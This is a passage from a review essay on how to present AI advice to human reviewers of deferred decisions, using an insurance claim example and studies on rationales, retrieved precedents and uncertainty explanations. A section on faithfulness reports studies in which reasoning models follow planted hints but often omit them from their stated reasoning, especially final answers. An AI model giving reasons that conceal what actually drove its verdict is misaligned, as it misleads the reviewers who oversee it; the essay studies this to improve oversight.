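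Participants responded differently to the model's right and wrong verdicts. Strong and colleagues report that the guidance helped people reach the correct final decision both when they were wrong and when the model was. But these were yes-or-no questions, and participants saw the guidance only after disagreeing with the model. When the model was wrong, any participant who saw its reasons had already answered correctly, so the guidance could not improve the answer. When both were wrong, they agreed, and the participant saw no guidance. All of the improvement therefore came from cases the model got right.

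The pilot also had no group that learned of the disagreement without seeing reasons. Knowing that the model disagreed might have been enough to make people reread the report and find their mistake. To separate the two effects, the insurance desk could ask reviewers for an answer first, then show half of them only the model's verdict and the other half the verdict with reasons. Reviewers would have extra reading only on the claims where they disagreed with the model.

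*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), a later paper from the same group, tests a routing rule that determines whether the reviewer gets guidance at all. The rule could assign each decision to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who had seen the AI's assessment. On 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without an AI system's help, it reached 97.5% accuracy and deferred 38% of the decisions, compared with 92.3% accuracy when radiologists always had help. The rule performed this well even when its only input was the condition in question.

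The guidance there was the AI's predictions, not its reasons, so the result supports selective guidance more than showing reasons. Each X-ray also had a different mix of readers, and the researchers pooled their answers into one. A single radiologist might benefit from guidance on different conditions than the pool did.

### Logic questions and visual puzzles

The best result for written reasons comes from a study that used law-school admission questions. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten difficult questions each, chosen so that OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 got six right and four wrong. All the students saw the AI's answer, and three of the four groups saw something more. The last column shows how often students answered correctly when the AI was wrong.

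| What students saw | Accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points compared with showing the answer alone. They helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so their advantage over the answer alone doesn't depend on how accurate the model is. Only the students who saw explanations beat the AI's 60% accuracy, which is also the accuracy of the desk's model on deferred claims. But they still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. Every group had AI help, so the experiment can't show whether students did better with the explanations than they would have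 without AI.

The explanations probably succeeded partly because they covered every answer option. A student who doubted the AI's choice could read a sentence or two about each alternative. The researchers didn't test a version that justified only the AI's choice, so this remains a guess.

The questions also differed from deferred cases because the researchers picked them for being hard, not because the AI was unsure. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and a system that deferred only when confidence was low would have decided those questions without a person. ChatGPT-5's explanations of cases it was unsure about might be vaguer, or more open about the alternatives.

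In a first experiment with shape puzzles, explanations raised students' confidence but not their accuracy. The 27 students chose the missing panel in a pattern, saw an AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose significantly, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, when they saw the explanation.

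A second experiment gave 100 students harder puzzles, with the AI again right on six out of ten. Students without help were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with AI support saw a bare answer, a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities. They scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. Students who saw written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though with 20 people in each group the difference could be due to chance.

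Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to check against a written question than against a picture. That fits the results, but the instructions to the AI also differed, so its explanations of the puzzles defended a single answer while those of the logic questions discussed all the possible answers. The two tasks also used different models, and the researchers say they can't tell which difference mattered.

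Claim files are mostly text, so the logic questions are the better guide for the insurance desk. However, a logic question contains everything needed to judge an argument about it, whereas a reviewer who reads "the leak was sudden" can't test that without checking the meter readings or phoning the plumber.

### Reasons tied to conditions that a reviewer can check

Most language models produce a verdict and its reasons in one stream of text, and nothing guarantees that one follows from the other. VERDICT, a system for matching patients to clinical trials, separates the steps. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes how it works:

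1. A language model turns the trial's entry criteria into separate conditions, such as "cancer at stage IV" or "kidney function above a set level".
2. It searches the patient's record for each condition. It marks the condition as observed, as filled in by a stated policy for missing information, or as unresolved.
3. A *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, decides whether the patient is eligible.
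4. A second solver finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision.
5. A language model puts the result into words, including the assumptions and the facts that would change the outcome.

In the kitchen floor case, such a system might report that its decision is to pay, that it assumed the leak began on the day water use jumped, and that evidence the joint had leaked for more than two weeks would reverse the decision. The reviewer would then know to ask the plumber how long the joint had been leaking.

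If the language model misreads the file, the solver will draw valid conclusions from a false premise. VERDICT was still somewhat more accurate than the systems it was compared with. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, its F1 score with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was 90.0, compared with 88.4 for the best system that used only a language model. In a second test, the researchers traced all 59 decisions that disagreed with the official answers. Only ten came from misread criteria, while 31 came from how the system had filled in missing information. VERDICT lists such assumptions in its rationale, so a reviewer who checked them would be checking the source of most of the disagreements.

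Nobody has measured whether reviewers would catch them. The study recorded one clinician's preferences, not the accuracy of anyone's decisions. In 16 comparisons with one rival system's rationales, the clinician preferred VERDICT's in 13 and called three a tie. In 16 comparisons with another rival's, the clinician preferred VERDICT's in 11 and the rival's in three, and called two a tie.

A clinician's preference for a rationale is weak evidence that the decision it supports is correct. In each set of 16 pairs, the researchers included eight in which VERDICT's decision disagreed with the reference answer. Against the first rival, the clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale in 13 pairs and never preferred the rival's, so at least five of the preferred rationales supported decisions that were wrong by the reference answer. Those rationales may have made the mistakes easy to see or made them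 look well founded, and we can't determine which by asking only which rationale is more useful.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The main objection to rationales is that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. A rationale is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually reached its verdict. People can't tell whether a rationale is faithful by reading it, because an unfaithful one can be just as plausible.

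The VERDICT study tested whether the reasons other systems gave for rejecting patients were real and complete. The researchers edited the rejected patients' records so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the systems again. If the reasons were real and complete, the patients should now have been eligible, but the systems changed their decision in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician who audited a sample of the edits judged about 80% of them valid, so faulty edits alone can't explain rates this low. VERDICT passes the test by design for the conditions its solver works with.

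Another test deliberately introduces an influence on the model's answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

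In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which Young builds on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young found higher rates, 69.7% overall and between 39.7% and 89.9% depending on the model. Larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones. Models acknowledged a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and a hint about their own earlier answer only 35.5%.

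Claim files contain few leaked answers but many earlier decisions and colleagues' opinions. If a senior adjuster had written "looks sudden to me" in the kitchen floor file, the model might follow the note but give the meter readings as its reason.

The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its earlier result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Replacing the language model that judged the chains of thought with a procedure that first searched for keywords raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. The keyword search accepted any mention of a professor, whereas the language model assessed whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion.

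Even a faithful chain of thought may not help a reviewer who sees only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where models had followed a hint and searched both the chain of thought and the final answer for words related to that hint.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and final answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
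| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint's influence in about two thirds of the cases. Results varied widely by model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned the hint in a final answer but mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought. Keyword searches can miss paraphrases but are unlikely to have created a gap this large.

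Showing reviewers the whole chain of thought would reveal more, but it would also give them more to read. Chains of thought in *Lie to Me* typically ran from about 600 to 2,900 words per question, depending on the model. Reading that much for each of 150 claims could take longer than reading the files.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model was given, and warns that searching for particular words can mislead. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. But an omission matters to a reviewer if it conceals the consideration that decided the case, and tests that use such hints count only cases in which the hint changed the answer.

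Guided deferral has a similar gap between the reasons and the verdict. In the spinal study, participants saw a verdict that averaged two predictions, one from the model's written answer and one from a separate classifier that read the model's internal state. The written reasons went with the first prediction only, so when the classifier outweighed it, they could support a different verdict from the one shown.

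### When a legal expert read the highlights

Highlighted passages seem safer because the system can choose them by measuring their effect on the model. Namazov and colleagues checked whether such passages also make sense to a lawyer. They trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, then used the methods MaRC and ISR to extract the classifier's reasons.

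MaRC did well on measures of faithfulness. After rescaling against a blank document, it scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen words. A legal expert then read the extracts from ten cases in which the court had found a violation. The expert judged that MaRC's extracts neither supported that outcome nor were enough to establish it in seven of the ten cases, and that the same was true of ISR's extracts in nine.

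Many of the extracts were barely intelligible. ISR's highlights from one property dispute included "on appeal . 15 . on 13" and "for the flat .". Another legal expert, working by hand on the same cases, chose whole paragraphs that kept the events in order. These had fewer words in total than MaRC's extracts, so length wasn't the problem.

The fragments were harder for the expert to understand than they would be for a reviewer, because the expert saw them without the rest of the case. An insurance reviewer would see them highlighted in the full file, where "joint corroded" is easy to understand. The sample was also small, with one expert reading ten cases.

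Nonsensical highlights could still be useful if they faithfully show what the model relied on. A reviewer who learns that the model's verdict depends on a paragraph number has good reason to ignore the verdict. But the reviewer would have to know that the model is at fault, not the method that chose the highlights. Even the automatic tests gave conflicting results on this. When the researchers removed the highlighted words and retrained the classifier, neither MaRC nor ISR performed best.

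### True facts in an unfaithful rationale

The objection that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones matters less for a reviewer than for an engineer who wants to repair the model, because the reviewer's job is to decide the claim, not to find out how the model works. If water use did jump on the day of the report, that is relevant whether or not it influenced the model, and the reviewer can confirm it in a minute.

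This reply covers the facts in a rationale but not what the reviewer infers from the verdict. If the model followed the senior adjuster's note but cited only the meter readings, a reviewer who has read the note may think the adjuster and the model independently favoured paying, when the model merely repeated the adjuster's judgement. Checking the rationale wouldn't expose this mistake, because nothing in it is false.

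The reply also fails when reviewers use the reasons to test the verdict. A reviewer who discovers that the plumber's test caused the jump in water use may reject "pay" as unfounded, but the verdict could still be right if the model actually relied on photographs of a burst pipe. A reviewer who finds the stated reason sound also learns little about the verdict if it rests on something else.

If the value of a rationale lies in its facts, the desk could show those facts without the verdict, as the evidence display does. On the deferred sentences tested by Jain and colleagues, that display did no harm where the model was wrong, but adding the rationale and verdict did harm. A rationale adds the step from the facts to a conclusion. That step is the difficult part of a logic question, and of a claim that turns on how an exclusion clause applies to undisputed facts. The kitchen floor claim, however,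 depends on when a joint began to drip, which reasoning cannot settle. The desk could therefore try rationales in disputes over a policy's wording and show only evidence in disputes over what happened.

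## The case for showing similar past cases

A rationale gives a reviewer the model's reading of one claim file. Similar past cases show how earlier claims like it turned out, which the file doesn't contain. For the kitchen floor claim, the desk could show a few past pipe claims with their facts and outcomes and let the reviewer make the comparison.

Supporters of this display argue that it fits the way people already decide. Judges reason from precedent, and an experienced adjuster often remembers a similar claim. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) cites cognitive science research suggesting that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences. Software in the field of *case-based reasoning* works on the same principle. It finds similar solved cases, reuses their solutions, and revises them where they don't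 fit.

Reviewers can also judge for themselves how similar a past case is, even if they don't know how a model arrived at 62%. They can see that an old claim involved a split hose and this one a corroded joint, and decide whether the difference matters. Precedents may keep reviewers consistent with one another too. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, mention a rule from legal theory by which a past decision binds any later case that is at least as strong for the side that won. If the desk once paid for a leak with weaker signs of suddenness, a reviewer who denies the kitchen floor claim should be able to explain how it differs.

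### How a system finds them

Most systems retrieve similar cases in four steps:

1. A model turns every past claim into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. For images, the numbers usually come from the last layer of a classifier before it gives its verdict.
2. The same model turns the new claim into a list of the same length.
3. A program measures how close the new list is to each of the old ones.
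4. It sorts the past claims by closeness and returns the nearest few with their outcomes.

A common measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*. For two lists A and B, it is

(A · B) / (|A| |B|)

where A · B multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and |A| and |B| are their lengths as arrows in space. Real embeddings often have a thousand or more numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the kitchen floor claim is (0.8, 0.6) and an old claim for a split hose is (0.6, 0.8), both arrows have length 1 and the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. For a stolen bicycle at (−0.6, 0.8), it is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.

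*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) describes this method for online messages, using the five most similar past messages and the decisions on them. For one dataset, the search covers only messages from the same forum, because forums have different rules. An insurer could likewise search only claims made under the same policy wording.

### Six past claims that split four to two

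Suppose these are the six claims nearest to the kitchen floor, starting with the closest.

| Past claim | Water use | What the plumber found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen floor, $5,200 | Jumped in a day | Split hose | Valid |
| Kitchen floor, $3,900 | Rose over weeks | Corroded joint | Not valid |
| Bathroom floor, $4,400 | Jumped in a day | Cracked valve | Valid |
| Kitchen ceiling, $6,100 | Jumped in a day | Burst pipe | Valid |
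| Laundry floor, $2,700 | Jumped in a day | Loose fitting | Valid |
| Kitchen floor, $5,000 | Rose over weeks | Corroded joint | Not valid |

A reviewer who only counts outcomes gets four out of six, or 67%. That is close to the model's 62% and influences the reviewer much as a verdict of "pay" would. Counting can also replace a verdict. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that decides by a vote among retrieved precedents. On comments from three Reddit communities, the system caught 90% to 92% of the violations, and 87% to 90% of the comments it flagged were violations.

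A reviewer who reads the six claims also learns that the kitchen floor claim matches the valid ones on water use and the invalid ones on the corroded joint, and that none of the six combines the two. So no precedent settles the claim, but the comparison suggests asking the plumber whether a corroded joint can give way in a day.

The count itself is weak evidence. Even if the six claims were a random sample of perfectly comparable claims, finding four valid would be consistent with a true valid share of about 22% to 96%.

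### Neighbours for one answer or for each

The desk can also search by outcome. Since the model favours "pay", the desk could retrieve only valid claims, or it could retrieve the nearest valid claim and the nearest invalid one. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, call the one-sided display *justification*. They call the display with a neighbour from every class *neutral decision support* if it leaves out the model's verdict.

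Justification has a weakness on hard cases. Similar past cases can usually be found for a wrong verdict too, and a reviewer who sees only those has nothing to compare them with. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *PCNN* with photographs of 200 bird species. Their 60 participants, none of them bird experts, saw an AI system's label for each bird and judged whether it was right. The labels were wrong on half of the images. One group of 33 participants saw five photographs of the species the AI had named, and the other 27 saw one photograph of each of the five species it ranked most likely. The last two rows below show the averages recalculated for other levels of AI accuracy.

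| | Five photographs of one species | One photograph of each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| If the AI were right on 60% | about 64% | about 68% |
| If the AI were right on 89% | about 83% | about 76% |

Photographs from several species made participants more doubtful in general, but also better at telling right labels from wrong ones. Participants accepted right labels 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones when they saw one species, and 29 points more often when they saw five.

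Which display works better depends on the model's accuracy. Showing several species gave higher accuracy only if the AI was right on less than about 71% of the images. The AI was right on 89% of the full test set, so a system that advised on every case would do better with one-sided neighbours. The desk's model is right on 60% of deferred claims, so one-sided neighbours would do worse there.

Both groups saw the AI's label, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do with neutral neighbours and no label. It also had no group without photographs, so it doesn't show whether either display was better than no photographs at all.

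### Neighbours on low-confidence images

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers did include such a group. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) asked about 700 people to accept or reject the AI's labels for pictures of everyday objects or birds. Everyone saw the label and a confidence score. Some also saw up to five neighbours, all from the class the AI had named, and others saw neighbours with boxes marking the parts the AI had matched between the two pictures.

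The researchers then worked out what would have happened if the AI had decided the images it was confident about and left the rest to people. The table shows people's accuracy on the images left to them, at confidence thresholds that would defer 12% to 14% of all images.

| What people saw | Everyday objects | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 84% | 57% |
| With neighbours | 73% | 51% |
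| With neighbours and marked parts | 77% | 64% |

People shown ordinary neighbours were less accurate on both tasks. The marks seem to have helped with birds, since people who saw the same kind of neighbours with the marks hidden were right only 53% of the time. At the insurance desk, the equivalent would be to highlight the facts that made an old claim count as similar. A reviewer could then disregard an old claim that matched only on the amount and the room.

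These figures probably exaggerate the harm that neighbours would do in actual reviews of deferred cases. The researchers deliberately included as many wrong labels as right ones, and the wrong ones were concentrated among the low-confidence images. For the group without neighbours, about nine in ten of the labels on the images the table covers were wrong, so that group's accuracy in the table mostly measures how often people rejected wrong labels. The groups also worked with different classifiers and images, which could explain part of the gap.

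### Cases that are close only for the model

One picture in that study showed an ibex against a blue sky. An AI that classified images by finding the most similar stored pictures labelled it "parachute", because the closest matches were parachutes against blue skies. A person would not have called those pictures similar. In claim files, the AI might similarly match a leaking roof with a leaking pipe because both files contain the same contractor's standard letter.

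Such mismatches arise because a classifier is trained to separate classes, and how close it places two cases is only a by-product. It may use patterns that people find irrelevant or can't see. It can also place the members of a class so close together that the one nearest a new case may not look much like it.

Liu and colleagues object to the easy fix of training a second model to imitate people's sense of similarity and letting it choose the examples. The examples would then have nothing to do with how the first model reached its verdict, so they call this persuasion rather than justification. Unfaithful rationales have the same problem, since they give reviewers reasons that the verdict did not rest on.

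Their solution is to train one model for both jobs. They showed people a reference image r and asked which of two others looked more like it. If s is the image people chose and t the one they rejected, the training loss is

λ · [−Σ log p(y | x)] + (1 − λ) · [Σ max(0, d(r, s) − d(r, t) + 1)]

The left-hand part is the usual classification loss, which shrinks as the model gives more probability to the right answer y for each image x. The right-hand part is the *triplet loss*, where d is the distance between two embeddings. If s is at distance 2.0 from the reference and t at 2.4, the penalty is 0.6, and it falls to zero once t is at least 1 farther from the reference than s. The researchers set λ, which balances the two parts, to weight them equally.

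They collected 4,000 such judgements on butterflies and moths and 2,000 on chest X-rays. New participants then classified images, each shown beside one example from each class, without seeing a verdict from the model. Each way of choosing the insect examples was tested with 30 people.

| How the examples were chosen | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest, by an ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
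| At random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest, by the combined model | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The paper's abstract reports gains over random examples of 17.8 points for insects and 13.2 for X-rays. The text also reports gains of 34.8 and 15.3 points over the ordinary classifier's neighbours. The comparison with random examples is more worrying for anyone using standard retrieval, because an ordinary classifier's neighbours were no better than random examples on X-rays and much worse on insects.

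Liu and colleagues also showed people neighbours from the image's own class and asked which model's looked more like the image. People chose the combined model's neighbours in only 53% of comparisons for insects and 52% for X-rays, and the second result wasn't significant. Such a small difference can hardly explain a gain of 35 points. The examples from the opposite class may have mattered more, but participants didn't compare those.

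The results are also hard to apply to deferred cases. The participants were laypeople, and the classifiers were about 97% accurate, so the classifiers' verdicts alone would have been more accurate than those of any group in the table. When a classifier is that accurate, the nearest example from the right class tends to be clearly closer to the case than the nearest one from the wrong class, and people can pick the better match. A deferred case often lies between the classes, where both examples may match about equally well.

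Everyone in these experiments saw examples, so the results don't compare examples with no help. Even if examples do help, their content may contribute little to the benefit. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews and found that showing people two nearest-neighbour reviews reliably improved their decisions, but so did highlighting words at random.

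### Nine readers in a dermatology clinic

The largest reported gain among professionals comes from a small study in Zurich, *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation* (Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues, 2023). Eight residents and a dermatologist with over 25 years of experience each diagnosed 100 images of skin lesions, choosing among seven categories. After a one-day break, they diagnosed the same images again, with the six nearest images from a labelled collection shown beside each one.

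Average accuracy rose from 62.2% to 84.9%. Across all nine readers, 224 wrong diagnoses became right and 20 right ones became wrong. Readers mistook 81 harmless or less serious lesions for melanoma, down from 171, and missed 14 of 64 melanomas, down from 21. Their confidence rose mostly on the diagnoses they got right.

The design makes it hard to say how much of the 23-point gain came from the retrieved images. Everyone worked without help first, and no group looked at the images twice without help, so practice or a second look could explain some of it. The researchers rotated the images to make them harder to recognise, and a second look alone seems unlikely to add that much. But Tschandl and colleagues found no gain from similar images in their much larger experiment. Gassner and colleagues point out that their own retrieval was considerably more accurate, although on different images.

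The label shared by most of the six images was right 89.2% of the time, and seven of the nine readers would have scored higher by copying it. The display may therefore have helped largely by giving readers an answer that was usually right. On deferred cases that label would be wrong far more often, and readers who had learned to follow it would make more mistakes.

### When nothing in the store is close

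A search for the six nearest cases always returns six, even if none is similar. A reviewer with an unusual claim, such as a floor ruined by a burst aquarium, might see six dishwasher leaks and treat them as precedents. To prevent this, the display could show "no close match" when no past claim falls within a set distance. This would also warn the reviewer that the model had little data on such claims.

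In the dermatology study, 95% of the images retrieved for ordinary moles also showed ordinary moles. For a group of conditions that includes actinic keratosis, a precancerous skin change, only 56% of the retrieved images came from the same group. That group made up about 2% of the collection, but its rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, because retrieval worked almost perfectly for an even rarer type of lesion. Rare conditions are easy to match if they look distinctive, but the system often retrieves the wrong condition when a rare one resembles a common one.

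Deferral would make this problem more frequent. A model's confidence tends to be low on cases that resemble two conditions, and rare classes such as fraud are often overrepresented among deferred cases. A reviewer could therefore see a subtle fraud alongside six similar past cases that were all legitimate.

### When past outcomes are wrong

The outcomes in the store may be earlier reviewers' decisions, which aren't always right. If the desk's reviewers get 70% of deferred claims right, then on average nearly two of the six outcomes shown beside a new claim are wrong. If reviewers share a misunderstanding of the slow-leak clause, all six could agree and be wrong, and the next reviewer's decision would add a seventh wrong outcome to the store.

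Wrongful payments are also more likely than wrongful denials to stay uncorrected, because a policyholder may appeal a wrongful denial but seldom complains about a wrongful payment. This would bias the store towards paying. If the store includes claims that the model decided alone, a reviewer may also mistake the model's own decisions for independent precedents.

In November 2026, Yao and colleagues used language models in place of reviewers to measure how much a recorded outcome can matter. The models decided 65 borderline requests under simplified versions of nine real policies from companies and agencies such as Airbnb and the US tax authority. In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rental ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided this request six times under each of several conditions. The past cases were near-copies of the request, with facts that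 made the case for a refund either weaker or stronger.

| Past cases shown | Approvals in six tries |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Three weaker cases, marked "deny" | 0 |
| The same cases, marked "approve" | 6 |
| The same cases, with no decision | 6 |
| Three stronger cases, with no decision | 0 |

Relabelling the three cases reversed the decision. Over all 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 points. Telling the model not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect to 29.1 points. Three other models also followed the labels, but Yao and colleagues detected no effect in the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

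Even with the decisions removed, stronger past cases made all six Claude and GPT models less likely to approve the new request, apparently because it looked weak beside them. When a keyword search supplied past cases, Opus agreed with a panel of human annotators about 20 points less often than it did without any, even though those cases were correctly labelled.

The study tested models, not people, so it can't show whether an insurance reviewer would follow a mislabelled precedent or judge a claim by contrast with the similar cases shown. Its findings do apply directly to a desk whose language model reads retrieved cases before writing a verdict or rationale. There, an error in a past case's recorded outcome could reach the reviewer twice, once in the precedent and once in the model's advice. A desk that shows past cases should therefore check the stored outcomes, starting with the claims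 its system retrieves most often.

### Teaching with examples before review begins

Reviewers can also study past cases in training, before they see any live claims. Mozannar and colleagues developed a method for choosing a few examples that teach people when to rely on an AI system. They assume that when people face a new case, they recall any teaching example that is similar enough and apply its lesson, and otherwise follow their old habits. A program picks the examples one at a time, each time adding the one that would prevent the most mistakes under that assumption.

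In each lesson, the learner answers a question and then sees the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next, the learner sees two examples, one just inside the group of cases the lesson applies to and one just outside it. Finally, the learner writes down a rule about when to trust the AI.

The researchers tried this on 150 online workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. One group of 50 studied nine examples chosen by the method, then took a test in which they could answer each question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. Another 50 had no teaching but could look at the AI's answer first. The two groups did about equally well, scoring 58.2 and 57.6 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers.

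Half of the taught group wrote down the right lessons and scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. Some of that difference may be because careful workers both learn more and answer better. The taught group scored higher than the untaught group on questions people kept for themselves (67.6 compared with 57.6), but lower on questions they handed to the AI (50.7 compared with 57.8).

The simulated AI in this experiment was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others, so each lesson could be stated in one sentence. Mozannar and colleagues had first examined a real model and found only a few small areas where its errors clustered. The desk could look for such clusters among its past deferred claims. If the model turned out to be unreliable whenever a plumber reported corrosion, new reviewers could learn that from a few examples in an afternoon and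 would have nothing extra to read on each claim afterwards.

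## The case for telling reviewers why the model was unsure

Probabilities, reasons and similar past cases all help a reviewer find the answer, but they don't show what kind of work a claim needs. The 62% for the kitchen floor claim could come from balanced evidence, an unusual claim or a missing page. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) points out that a model that gives a confidence score can't necessarily identify why it might be wrong.

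The desk could instead state the cause of the doubt: "The meter readings suggest a sudden leak, but the invoice suggests a slow one." This gives the reviewer a question to settle without recommending an answer. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) similarly argues that specialists could use such explanations to focus on the features the model treats as anomalous.

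### Four causes and what to do about them

| Why the claim reached a person | Example | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| It lies between two answers | The meter readings and the invoice point in opposite directions | Weigh the evidence |
| It is unlike the training data | A burst aquarium ruined the floor | Investigate afresh |
| Information is missing or contradictory | The invoice has no date, or two documents give different dates | Request a document or phone someone |
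| A rule requires a person | The claim is for more than $25,000 | Apply the policy behind the rule |

A reviewer who isn't told why the model was unsure has to find out. Suppose 40 of the 150 deferred claims lack a document, and reviewers typically read for ten minutes before they notice. Naming the missing document at the start would save up to 400 minutes, even if it changed no decisions.

A reviewer who knows the cause also knows how to treat the model's other output. For the burst aquarium, the model's probabilities are based on claims that have little in common with this one, so the reviewer should probably ignore them. If a rule sent the claim to a person, the model may have been 97% sure, and the reviewer would be wrong to take the deferral as a sign of doubt.

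Causes of uncertainty can overlap. The kitchen floor claim falls between two answers, but perhaps only because the plumber never wrote down how long the joint had been dripping. In that case, calling the plumber would help more than spending another hour weighing the evidence.

### Telling a borderline claim from an unfamiliar one

A single certainty score can hide the difference between these causes. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, study models that store a few typical examples of each class, called *prototypes*, and give a new case the class of the nearest one. The model may reject a case because it is too close to the boundary between classes or because it is very different from the training data. One of their certainty measures is

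(d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

where d₁ is the distance to the nearest prototype and d₂ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. If the kitchen floor is at distances 2 and 2.2, its certainty is 0.2/4.2, or about 0.05. If the burst aquarium is at distances 40 and 44, its certainty is 4/84, which is also about 0.05. The score is the same, but the distances show that the kitchen floor resembles both valid and invalid claims, while the aquarium resembles neither.

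Designers can also write the deferral rule to defer cases for a specific reason. *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models* (2020) describes a model that can reject a case because its signals contradict each other, so the system can give reviewers that contradiction as the reason.

### What would have made the model decide

Suppose a simplified model scores claims on two inputs. The first, a, measures how sharply water use jumped, and the second, b, measures how much wear the plumber reported. The score is 2a − b. The model pays if the score is 1 or more, denies if it is −1 or less, and defers in between. The kitchen floor claim has a = 1 and b = 1.5, which gives a score of 0.5, so the model defers.

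A *counterfactual* explanation gives the smallest change after which the model would have decided. Artelt and colleagues find it by minimising the total change to the inputs, which here is

|a′ − a| + |b′ − b|

where a′ and b′ are the changed values and must make the model certain enough to decide. Paying requires the score to rise by 0.5. The model could get there by raising a by 0.25 or lowering b by 0.5. Denying would require a change of at least 0.75. The counterfactual is therefore "If a had been 1.25, the model would have paid."

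The reviewer can't change how much water leaked, but can check whether the recorded figure is right. But this counterfactual also shows that the model favours paying, and the reviewer may anchor on that as they would on any other verdict.

A *semifactual* explanation describes a change to the inputs after which the model would still have deferred. *Even if* (Artelt and Hammer, 2022) looks for large changes that involve few inputs and do not make the model less certain. In the example, raising b from 1.5 to 2.9 would give a score of −0.9, which is still inside the band, so the explanation would be "Even if b had been 2.9, the model would still have deferred." The method can produce several such explanations, each changing different inputs.

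Artelt and Hammer suggest that a semifactual can show people where effort would be wasted. They also warn of an "evil" use, persuading people that nothing could change the outcome. A semifactual could also mislead a reviewer in the example, where raising b to 2.9 leaves the deferral in place but moves the score from the paying side of zero to the denying side. A reviewer who concluded that the plumber's report made no difference might skip the evidence that matters most to the claim.

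Finding these changes is easy for a score with two inputs. For models of any kind, Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, use an approximation:

1. They generate cases similar to the deferred one.
2. They record which of these the model would also defer.
3. They fit a small decision tree that predicts the deferrals.
4. They take a counterfactual from the tree, or list the inputs the tree relies on most.

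*L2loRe*, by Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti, uses counterfactuals earlier in the process. Its classifier measures its confidence by how far a case is from its counterfactuals, and uses this measure to determine when to abstain. The explanation and the deferral are therefore both based on counterfactuals.

### The smallest set of facts that guarantees a deferral

A reviewer might also ask which facts were enough to make the model defer, whatever else the file contained. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) answers this for linear models, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs. Its method, MINABRO, looks for the smallest set of inputs whose values keep the score inside the deferral band however the other inputs vary within their ranges.

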